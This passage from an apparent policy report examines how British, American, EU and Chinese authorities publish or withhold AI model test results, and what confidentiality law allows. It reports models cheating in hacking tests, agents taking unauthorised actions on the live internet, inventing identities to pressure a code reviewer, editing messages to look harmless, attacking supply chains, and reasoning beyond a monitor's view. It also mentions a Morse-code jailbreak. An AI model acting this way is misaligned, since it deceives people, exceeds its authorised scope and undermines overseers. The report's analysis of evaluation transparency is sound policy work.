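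The policy has no deadline for publication, so the institute could withhold a result for a year without violating it. The policy gives developers no right to review, delay or block a report, but it doesn't rule out such a right in a private agreement. Its restriction on proprietary information also gives officials a reason to withhold whatever a company considers a trade secret.

The UK government may not even disclose whether a model has been tested. In January 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested" because of commercial and security sensitivities, but that the institute aimed to publish results where it could, according to Parallel Parliament's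 *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In March, he gave a similar answer to a question about xAI's model, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Grok* (2026).

If there is no report on a model, outsiders can't tell whether the institute never tested it or found something alarming and told only the developer.

### From anonymous scores to the Frontier AI Trends Report

The institute published its first set of test results in May 2024, using colours in place of the models' names. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) covered the release. Readers could learn what leading models could do, but the results didn't help a company choose between two products.

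The two joint reports with the American centre in late 2024 named their models, but they remained exceptions for another year. By December 2025, the AI Security Institute had evaluated more than 30 models. The institute acknowledged that it had "primarily shared our results within government channels and with AI companies". By then it had published blog posts devoted to five named models, about one in six of those it had tested, though some of its technical papers may name others.

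That month it published the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which combines two years of results to show how fast models are improving. In some areas, performance was doubling every eight months. The success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from 9% in late 2023 to 50% in 2025, according to the law firm CMS, and models had overtaken PhD-level experts on biology questions.

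A combined report suits officials and companies that need to prepare for the next models, whoever makes them. It also lets the institute publish some findings on chemistry and biology, where scores for a named model might show an attacker which one to use. But readers can't see how much of a trend comes from the institute's choice of models. If it tested mostly mid-range models in 2023 and only the strongest in 2025, progress would look faster than it was.

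### Reports on named models in 2026

In 2026, UK AISI began to publish much more about individual models, including closed American ones. These are the main examples:

| Published | Models named | Subject | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Hacking | Solved 73% of expert-level puzzles and completed a simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Around the end of April | GPT-5.5 | Hacking | Solved 71.4% of expert-level tasks; second model to complete the simulated attack |
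| May | A newer version of Mythos Preview | Hacking | Completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second one in 3 of 10 |
| July | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | About level with closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier |
| July | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos Preview | Cheating in hacking tests | Cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs |
| August | Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs |
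| September | GPT-6 Astra | Unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain, in simulations | More frequent than with earlier OpenAI models |

Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but considered it too powerful for general release. The institute published its results within weeks, so the British public could read a government's test scores for a dangerous model they couldn't yet use. The post didn't explain how to carry out an attack, and it ended with advice on how organisations can protect themselves.

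The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* is also fairly open about method. The simulated attack, The Last Ones, is the same 32-step break-in that Kimi K3 faced in July, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. The institute explained how many attempts each model got and how much text each could process. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary computer network that came first, so the failure doesn't show that it is bad at attacking industrial equipment.

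A month later, the AI Security Institute updated the result after receiving a newer version of the model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) gives the new scores, 6 of 10 on The Last Ones and 3 of 10 on Cooling Tower. The rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones is weak evidence by itself that the newer version is better. If two equally good versions had nine successes in 20 attempts between them, the newer one would have at least six of the nine about 18% of the time. Completing Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, is stronger evidence.

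Small differences between the reports deserve similar caution. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%. Mythos Preview had scored 73% on expert-level tasks in the report on it a few weeks earlier. The tasks or settings may have changed, and a gap of under three points doesn't establish which model is better at hacking.

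The cheating study is probably the least flattering to the developers. Each test had rules and an intended method, but all five models sometimes took shortcuts or broke the rules. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 did so in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%) and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. With that many runs, GPT-5.4's rate has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way, so the gap with Mythos Preview is probably real. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 12.6%, which is too close to GPT-5.4's to distinguish the two.

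The July study of open models gives outsiders a second estimate to compare with the American figures. CAISI had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier overall and found it weakest at hacking. The AI Security Institute found a gap of only four to seven months on hacking. The two institutes used different tasks and measured the gap differently, so both could be right, but anyone who read only the American report would think the lag was better established than it is. The study also includes results from internal tests the British institute ran in 2025, so some of its findings do become public, about a year late.

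### Which models are missing

The closed models named in the blog's titles and summaries all come from Anthropic or OpenAI. The institute had early access to Google's Gemini 3 and has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, but its blog has no post devoted to Gemini, or to Grok. Perhaps Anthropic and OpenAI agree to publication more readily, or perhaps the institute chose the models that were best at hacking.

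UK AISI and CAISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July was less open about American models than UK AISI's own reports. The text compares Kimi K3 with "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" without naming them. Those models achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets the attacker run any code, on an average of 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 never did. The text also mentions four unnamed closed models that had completed the simulation The Last Ones, the best of them in 7 of 10 attempts. UK AISI had named Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 when it reported results on that simulation in the spring, and CAISI had named American models in its GLM-5.2 report six days before the joint assessment. So neither institute had a general rule against naming American models, and the omission may have been a choice made for this report.

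### The institute's report on its own mistake

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that models in one of its own tests had attacked real people's projects. The institute published its *Incident Report* (2026) in August, along with a longer technical report.

The institute was running a hacking challenge on seven models. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities to pressure the person who reviewed changes, and when somebody challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The reviewer rejected the code. The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving the test system and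 shut everything down within about an hour, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, but most of them came from a single line of activity, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Because the runs weren't independent, the share of runs with unauthorised actions is a poor estimate of how often the model would take such actions elsewhere. The institute also acknowledged that some prompts wrongly led the agent to think the task had no permitted solution.

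It told GitHub, where most of this happened, before telling the public, and worked with GitHub to clean up and warn the users involved. It planned an outside review by METR and published a follow-up on the model's behaviour in October. NIST, by contrast, never released its report on the 2024 red-teaming exercise, which would have embarrassed other people more than NIST.

### Who approves a British report

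No public document names the official who approves UK AISI's reports. The institute wrote that it had "decided to release" the Trends Report, while the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) explained why "the government is publishing this report". Both were accurate, because the institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It called itself an independent evaluator, but as part of a ministry it presumably needed at least the minister's tacit consent to publish.

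In July 2026, the government abolished that department. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reports that AI policy and dealings with the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. The UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* (2026) confirms that other ministries took over the old department's work. In September, Jade Leung became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

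The American centre moved closer to the White House in the same months. The British institute still published both its incident report and its critical findings on GPT-6 Astra after the reorganisation. So a tester can publish even when it is close to the head of government, though that closeness makes it easier for the government to block publication.

Parliament has had some trouble overseeing the institute. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to the institute's director, the committee's chair complained that the institute had left a request for a meeting in July unconfirmed until September (Byrne, 2026). The institute then proposed a date in the party conference recess, when the committee's members would be away.

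### Access without a legal power

The minister told Parliament in October 2025 that UK AISI tests models "in voluntary collaboration" with developers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A developer that can withhold its model from testing has little need for a veto over the report.

That arrangement came under strain in September 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had done so. About two weeks later, Kelly (2026) relayed reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* that both companies would withhold new models from the institute, which would be Anthropic's second refusal in a month.

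The institute published its findings on GPT-6 Astra three days after Kelly's article, so it could still test at least one of OpenAI's newest models, whether through a special arrangement or as an ordinary customer.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, but says its system of early access is under threat. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in British AI safety rules, including the lack of a legal power to obtain models. The committee, whose members come from three parties, pointed out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety.

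A legal power would reduce the developers' leverage, so the institute could publish an unwelcome finding without risking its access to the next model. The power wouldn't by itself make the institute publish anything, and the European Union, which has such a power, has so far published less than the institute.

### What European developers send and what they publish

Under the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, a developer whose model poses a systemic risk must give the AI Office a "Model Report" by the time the model goes on the market. The developer may take up to 15 more business days if it acts in good faith and sends an interim report first. The full report must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable. It includes the developer's evaluation results, random samples of the model's outputs from those evaluations, and any reports from independent outside evaluators.

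The public gets much less. Developers must publish a summary only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary describes the risk assessment and the protections in general terms, and the developer may remove anything that would weaken the protections or reveal sensitive commercial information.

If a model solved 60% of the tasks in a developer's hacking test, the AI Office would receive that score and some of the model's attempts. The public might read only that the developer had assessed hacking risks and found them acceptable with its protections in place. The developer is the first to decide what the public needs to know, and it has an obvious interest in disclosing little.

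Neither document is an official evaluation, because the results come from the developer's own tests. If the AI Office tests a model itself under Article 92, the AI Act doesn't require the Commission to publish the result, nor does it expressly require the Commission to publish a resulting order to fix or withdraw the model. People would almost certainly notice if a popular model were withdrawn, though, and the Commission usually announces large fines in other fields, such as competition law. People would then learn that a model had failed and perhaps why, but they might never see the scores.

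If a model did well, there would be no order or fine to announce, so the evaluation could remain secret even though buyers would find it useful.

The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The list would show which models are subject to the stricter duties, but not how well their providers meet them.

The most informative document since the Commission's enforcement powers began in August is its account of the scientific panel's November meeting. No published result of an official evaluation was known by early December, but four months is a short time to evaluate a model, give the developer a hearing and prepare a public version. The Commission decides whether to publish, and its confidentiality duties under Article 78 will limit what it can include.

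### Joint tests and the smaller institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects the British and American institutes with those of Japan, South Korea, Singapore and other countries. It has run several joint tests, mainly to check whether institutes in different countries get the same results from the same test.

The US Commerce Department described the first exercise, in November 2024, as a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1. The second used Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 and covered ten languages. Anyone could download these models, so the institutes did not have to negotiate with each developer over what they could publish. A third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents for fraud, hacking and leaks of sensitive information.

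The institutes published the results chiefly as lessons about how to test models. Small choices in testing can greatly affect the results. If a poor translation leads a test to mark a correct Korean answer wrong, for instance, the model will look less capable than it is. Institutes that agree on how to avoid such errors can rely on each other's tests, but a buyer learns little from the published results about which model is safest.

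The British government expected the network to go further on common standards in 2026. According to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, promised in April that best practice on evaluating models would come out at the network's July meeting. She also reported strong interest from other governments after the Mythos tests. The network met in Seoul, and UK AISI published a post on 23 July about best practice and the remaining open questions.

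The smaller institutes have individually taken a similar approach. Japan's institute published guides to evaluation and red-teaming in 2024. Singapore released a report in 2025 on a contest in which people from nine Asian countries looked for cultural bias in four language models. South Korea's institute probably wasn't publishing test results routinely in 2025, since ITIF was then proposing that it should.

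On 30 June 2026, Germany and the United Kingdom signed a joint statement on understanding and managing the risks of advanced AI. UK AISI's summary of the statement describes collaboration but mentions no commitment to publish test results.

### China's lists of approved services

Under Chinese rules from 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, publishes lists of the services that have completed this process. The lists give details such as the service's name, the company behind it, its filing number and the date, but they don't include test results.

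The assessment involves tests. A technical standard from February 2024 told companies to prepare at least 2,000 questions to check what the model writes. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it shouldn't answer and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The 5% limit is sensible, since a model could otherwise pass by refusing everything.

A service that refused 95% of the forbidden questions would look the same on the lists as one that refused 99.9%, although it would answer 50 times as many. The lists also leave out services that failed or are still waiting. Because the tests concentrate on what the model writes, including political content, being listed doesn't show whether the model could help someone break into a bank.

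Still, anyone can look up whether a Chinese service has official approval, which isn't possible under the American framework. A Chinese developer also knows that it has to file and which regulator will decide.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web, they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

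The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and "where appropriate" lets a signatory decide that a model doesn't need an outside test. The outside tester could also be a private firm, so the promise doesn't guarantee official evaluations. The alerts may be more useful. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its records only because OpenAI had made an announcement, and a quick private alert could prompt the same search at every other company. But alerts shared only among the signatories wouldn't inform the public.

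### How the arrangements compare

| Government or group | Usual trigger | Access | Usual publication | Decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A developer offers a model, or a strong Chinese model comes out | Voluntary agreements; downloads of open models | Reports on Chinese models | The Commerce Department formally; since June 2026, apparently the White House too |
| United Kingdom | The institute's estimate of risk | Voluntary agreements; downloads of open models | Selected reports on named models, and combined trends | UK AISI, under ministers; no named official |
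| European Union | The AI Office's choice, sometimes after an expert alert | Legal power to demand it | No test results so far; developers publish summaries of their own reports | The Commission for its own tests; developers for their summaries |
| International network | Agreement among the institutes | Mainly open models in the early tests | Lessons about testing methods | The participating institutes |
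| China | A company's plan to offer a public service | Compulsory assessment and filing | Lists of approved services, without scores | The Cyberspace Administration |

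## Developer confidentiality: contracts, trade-secret law and redaction

Even testers who are free to publish hold information that belongs to the developer. While examining an unreleased model, they may learn what it can do, when it will go on sale and how its safeguards work. Contracts and laws limit what they can disclose, and the public often learns of their findings from the developer instead.

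### What a developer has to protect

US law treats information as a trade secret if it is worth money because others don't know it and can't easily discover it, and if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. EU law has nearly the same definition.

A model's architecture and training methods fit this definition best, since a competitor could use them to build a better model. But testers often don't see them. British researchers get no information about how the top models are trained, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). A tester who only sends prompts and reads the answers has little information of this kind to leak.

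Information about release dates and unreleased capabilities is valuable for a shorter time. A company that learns in March about a rival's plans for May might release its own product sooner. After the launch, the date is public and customers can see what the model does.

A description of how a model's filters decide what to block stays sensitive as long as the developer uses those filters. It might be slightly useful to a competitor and much more useful to an attacker.

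Developers have the weakest claim to secrecy over unfavourable comparisons. Once a model is on sale, anyone who pays for access can test it. Publishing a bad score could cost the developer money if a rival used it in advertising, but the rival would learn nothing from it about how to build a model.

Here is an invented case to test the rules. On 1 May, official testers find a way to make an unreleased model write working malware. The developer releases the model on 15 May and finishes fixing the weakness on 1 June. In July, a journalist asks for the results. The file contains the testers' prompts and the developer's description of its filters. It also shows that the public could use the model for 17 days while both the developer and the government knew about the weakness.

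### Contracts

Executive Order 14409 leaves officials and developers to set most of the terms. Under the Federal Register text, access to a covered frontier model is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The limits on use could matter as much as those on disclosure. For example, they might stop the Commerce Department from relying on a test result when it considers export controls.

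The order also creates no rights that a company can enforce in court. A developer worried about leaks therefore needs a separate binding agreement or has to rely on other laws. If the benchmark results are classified, even the developer may not be allowed to publish its own model's score.

NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI as a framework for access to models. Neither the American nor the British government appears to have published the confidentiality clauses of its testing agreements, so outsiders don't know whether developers can review a report before it comes out.

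A right of review could let the developer comment on a report, delay its publication or veto it. If the developer can only comment, it gets time to correct errors and point out secrets, but the agency decides what to publish. In the invented case, the 17 days would stay in the report. A right to delay publication until 1 June would keep attackers from learning about the weakness while they could still exploit it. A veto would let the developer hide the whole episode permanently.

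Technology may reduce how much testers need to know. CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for secure computation between organisations, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*. Such software might let testers run secret questions on a model without holding its weights. They would still know the result, and somebody would still have to decide whether to publish it.

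### American law

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets, or confidential information about its processes and operations, without legal authorisation. Offenders can be imprisoned for up to a year and must be dismissed. In Chrysler Corp. v. Brown (1979), the Supreme Court held that a regulation can authorise disclosure only if it has the force of law and rests on a statute. No statute requires the American testing centre to publish its results, and a policy document such as the AI Action Plan probably doesn't authorise disclosure either. Officials therefore have a personal reason to leave out anything that might be confidential.

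Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) covers trade secrets. It also covers commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from a person, including a company, if the information is privileged or confidential.

For decades, courts often asked whether releasing information would cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media (2019), which began when a South Dakota newspaper asked how much each shop received in food stamps. The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. It did not decide whether the promise is required.

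The developer's description of its filters easily passes this test, so the journalist wouldn't get it. But the government's own testers discovered the failure, and courts have generally held that an agency does not "obtain from a person" what it produces itself. The journalist has a decent claim to the dates and the fact of the failure, although the agency can still withhold passages that would reveal what the company supplied. The testers also wrote the prompts, but officials might withhold those on security grounds.

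The type of contract could weaken that claim. The agreement with OpenMined is a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). Under federal law, a government laboratory can withhold the results of CRADA research from the public for up to five years if they would have been confidential had the company supplied them. The public does not know whether the testing agreements with developers are also CRADAs. If they are, the government might be able to withhold the failure even though its own staff found it.

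### European and British law

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they learn. It protects intellectual property, trade secrets and confidential business information, including source code, except where EU trade-secret law allows disclosure, such as to reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. Officials may demand only the data they strictly need and must delete it when they no longer need it.

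The Act doesn't define confidential business information, but EU judges have a test from competition law. In Bank Austria Creditanstalt v Commission (2006), the Court of First Instance held that information is protected if only a few people know it, disclosure could cause serious harm, and the interest at stake deserves protection. It added that a company fined for breaking competition law has no special claim to keep the details of its conduct from the public.

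If judges applied the same reasoning to AI, the filter description would stay secret but the 17 days probably wouldn't, especially if the Commission had fined the developer over them. The journalist could also request the information under the EU's regulation on access to documents, which protects commercial interests unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. But in other fields, courts have let the Commission presume that its investigation files are confidential, so the journalist might have to wait a long time.

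In Britain, the Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers UK AISI because the institute is part of the Cabinet Office, as the government's page *AI Security Institute* confirms. Section 41 of the Act exempts information that an authority obtained from someone else if releasing it would be a breach of confidence that the supplier could sue over. Section 43 exempts trade secrets and information whose release would, or would be likely to, harm someone's commercial interests. Even when section 43 applies, officials must release the information unless the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure.

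Section 41 would protect the filter description. The institute discovered the failure itself, so officials would more likely rely on section 43 to withhold it. Disclosure might harm the developer commercially by driving away customers. But by July the weakness is gone, and users have good reason to want to know about it. The journalist would probably win, unless officials could show that publication would make developers stop sharing models. Exemption 4 in the United States has no public-interest test, so British law is more favourable to the journalist on this point.

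Officials can also refuse to say whether they hold a result if confirming it would itself harm commercial interests. The minister followed similar reasoning when refusing to give Parliament a running commentary on tests, in the answer published by Parallel Parliament.

### Redaction rules in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act

Developers can also black out parts of documents that the law requires them to publish. The table compares California's SB 53 with two sections of the U.S. House bill.

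| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, section 4(f) | FRONTIER Act, section 5(m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Safety frameworks and reports on new models | Safety frameworks, reports on new models and yearly audits | Reports by the licensed assessors of very large developers |
| Who redacts | The developer | The developer | The developer, when it publishes the report |
| Grounds | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same, plus the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms" | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, risk-prevention mechanisms, public safety, national security, privacy |
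| Limit | Only what is necessary | None stated beyond the grounds | Only what is reasonably necessary |
| Justification | A description of what kind of material is missing and why, as far as the need for secrecy allows | A description of what kind of material is missing and why | The same |
| Who sees the full text | Nobody automatically; the developer keeps it for five years | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | The Under Secretary; the Attorney General on request |
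| Who can dispute a redaction | No special procedure | No special procedure | The Under Secretary, the Attorney General and participating state attorneys general |

"Risk-prevention mechanisms" is a broad ground for redaction. Explaining how a filter failed also involves describing the filter, so the developer in the invented case could redact the whole episode under section 4(f). Section 5(m) is stricter because the developer would have to explain why hiding the dates was reasonably necessary, and an official who thought it had redacted too much could ask for a review. The Under Secretary would then have 30 days to decide, and could read the full report in private.

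The House bill contradicts itself on the yearly audits. One clause gives the Under Secretary only a redacted copy of the audit report, but section 4(f) requires the developer to send an unredacted copy of anything it redacts. A developer could reasonably claim that sending either copy complies with the law.

The rules for assessors have a more serious gap. An assessor who decides that an earlier favourable finding is no longer valid must tell the Under Secretary and the developer within seven days, but the duty to publish covers only the regular assessment reports, which come out at least every six months. The public could therefore learn of the reversal after the government and the developer do. Journalists couldn't obtain the reports through FOIA either, because the bill exempts them and their supporting material.

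If a developer releases a model under confidentiality terms for security reasons, it could also delay its public report, provided that the Under Secretary receives the report by the time of that release. A model available only to selected partners could have no public report for as long as those terms lasted.

Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act would tell the American testing centre when to publish its own tests.

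### Official findings in system cards

A developer can reveal its own secrets without anyone's permission, but an official must check the contract and the law before revealing them. Official findings therefore often reach the public through the developer's system card.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) describes UK AISI's tests of the model. The institute gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra attacked targets outside the challenge. It wrote malicious code for open-source projects and invented identities to deceive their developers. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in only 2 of 500 runs.

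OpenAI published unflattering findings too, including the institute's warning that Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated. The card also cites UK AISI results suggesting that Astra can do much longer tasks without writing out its reasoning, which makes it harder to monitor.

But few customers will read that far. The card's opening overview, which lists the most important things to know about the launch's safety, presents Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope and omits the institute's supply-chain result. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, cites one of the company's own tests, in which Astra went beyond its authorised target 0% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 48%.

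UK AISI published its own post on 28 September, and its title mentions the attacks first. According to the summary on its blog, the attacks were more frequent than with previous OpenAI models. The card's section on these tests doesn't include that comparison. The omission may be innocent, because the institute was still running follow-up experiments when the card came out.

OpenAI's figures and the institute's could both be right, because the tests were different. But a customer who read only the launch post would not know that a government tester had found a 12% rate in a related test. The institute's title also leaves out the fact that a clearer instruction almost eliminated the behaviour.

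The two accounts of the institute's own accident in July also differ in what they include. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported on 4 August that the institute had disclosed 19 actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's account describes the two its own model took. OpenAI points out that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the open internet, which the institute also considered a possible cause. The account doesn't name Anthropic, whose model took the other 17, so readers need the institute's report to compare the developers.

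Selective reporting can also hide that a test took place. That may be why Transformer found no vulnerabilities credited to CAISI in the companies' documents. If a model does badly on two of eight official tests, the developer can report only the other six in the model's card without making a false statement.

California's law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would go a little further for reports on new models by banning developers from knowingly conveying "a false impression" on any subject the report must cover. That ban might cover the worst selective quotation, but good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time would be exempt. An outsider who had never seen the official result would also have trouble noticing an omission.

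### Would publication end cooperation?

Developers and officials can make a serious argument for keeping results confidential, because a secret test that leads to a repair is better for the public than no test. In the United States and the United Kingdom, a developer doesn't have to give the government access to its model. It gets expert testing and some political goodwill if it does, but a damaging report could outweigh those benefits. If the developer then stops sharing models, dangerous weaknesses may go unfound.

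OpenAI's behaviour in the summer of 2026 counts against the strong version of this argument. UK AISI published its study of cheating in July and its incident report in August, and both were unfavourable to OpenAI's models. OpenAI still let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release, as a Cabinet Office spokesperson confirmed in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. OpenAI then published some of the critical results itself.

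Anthropic also kept cooperating at first. UK AISI published scores for Mythos Preview in April and received a newer version in time for an update in May. But on 1 September, four weeks after the incident report attributed most of the unauthorised actions to Mythos 5, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute.

The timing fits the developers' argument, but there are other explanations. ITPro got no answer from Anthropic about its reasons. It cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic did give access to similar American organisations, and that British officials saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. Anthropic had also learned from the export controls in June how quickly its own government could object to foreign access. On the other hand, the American testing centre no longer publishes reports on individual American models, so a company that wanted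 to avoid publicity would also prefer American testers.

The later reports that both companies might withhold new models make the British case less reassuring. The institute published its post on Astra a few days after those reports, but it had tested the model before its release at the start of September. The post therefore doesn't show that OpenAI kept sharing new models.

The American experience is also hard to interpret. The testing centre published reports on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in late 2024, and both companies were still taking part when three more developers joined in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. But by then the centre hadn't published a report on an American model for 17 months, and the newcomers may have expected that to continue.

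Developers also withhold access from testers that have published no results. The British institute had published none by the spring of 2024, but OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had reportedly not yet let it test their new models before release. Meta's Nick Clegg complained about having to satisfy a different tester in every country.

This evidence is biased because UK AISI keeps much of its research private, as The Star notes. The published reports may be the ones developers minded least, so we can infer little from their reaction about how they would react if the institute published everything. The evidence does show that a government can publish some unflattering results about a named model and still get the same company's next model to test.

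This argument is much weaker in the EU, where a developer that refuses access risks a fine. The AI Office will therefore need a better reason for keeping a result secret than preserving the developer's goodwill.

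## Security reasons for withholding results and the case for publishing them

Trade-secret law mainly protects the developer, but governments also keep test results secret to protect the public. Fear of cyberattacks and biological weapons reportedly led the White House to halt CAISI's reports in June 2026. Some of these security reasons are strong, but none justifies withholding everything in a typical report.

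### Information hazards

An information hazard is a danger that arises when true information spreads. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), a brief on biology tests from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, also warns of attention hazards, which arise when a report alerts some readers to a possibility they had overlooked, even if it teaches them no technique.

Some weaknesses are so simple that a one-sentence description is enough to exploit them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions an AI system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code, a flaw researchers discovered only after the system's release. Officials who found such a weakness early would have to keep it secret until the developer fixed it.

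The same document warns that methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a model could be sensitive. If testers doubled a model's hacking score by giving it better tools, describing those tools would help an attacker do the same. Full test transcripts are riskier still. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) says they might contain information about specific pathogens or expose weaknesses in a model's safeguards.

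A score published without other details doesn't reveal any attack technique, but it could help an attacker choose a model. How much it helps depends on how hard it would be for the attacker to compare models without it. A criminal can try five models on a practice network over a weekend and see which one gets in. In biology, a person without training can't easily tell good advice from bad, so an official ranking would help a would-be attacker much more. The case for withholding the scores of named models is therefore stronger in biology than in hacking. UK AISI's recent record roughly fits this, since its 2026 reports on named models mostly concern hacking tests.

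Publishing capability results might also speed up AI development by attracting investment. An earlier essay, *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, acknowledges this drawback but argues that sharing such results still significantly reduces risk. It covers test designs, scores and descriptions of what models do well or badly. Models were far weaker then, so the argument supports publishing scores more strongly than publishing working attacks.

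### What a report can reveal about the state

Nuclear physics offers a strong historical example of useful secrecy. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, recount how scientists voluntarily held back papers that might have helped Nazi Germany build an atomic bomb. One showed that graphite would work very well in a reactor. German scientists got similar measurements wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. If the graphite paper had been published, they might have discovered their mistake.

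A government tester could be in a similar position today if it knew that a model could carry out an attack that a rival country thought was beyond the model. The test may also contain secrets. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that the abilities of the most capable state attackers are classified, so outsiders can only estimate them from limited public information. A test that imitated those attackers realistically would have to draw on intelligence, and a detailed report could show the attackers how much the NSA knows about their methods.

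But the Germans were misled by their own error, and a rival that measured correctly would have lost much less from the secrecy. Once a model is on sale, a foreign intelligence service can test it as often as it likes. Secrecy is more valuable for an unreleased closed model, because a rival can't test it. The intelligence argument is also weak for tests that use no secret knowledge, including most of the tests UK AISI and CAISI have published.

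Officials who keep a government report on a model secret can't easily stop others, such as a university, from publishing nearly the same result. Mark and Scher expect American courts to treat a scheme for classifying private AI research as a classic prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it happens. Courts presume such bans unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

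### Test questions in training data

Publishing a test's questions can ruin the test, because models may then be trained on them. Evaluators call this train-test overlap or contamination. Suppose a model could solve half of a set of 100 tasks without having seen the answers, but has memorised the answers to 30 of them. It solves those 30 and half of the remaining 70, so it scores 65 instead of 50. Officials would then overestimate how dangerous the model is, and a buyer would overestimate how useful it is.

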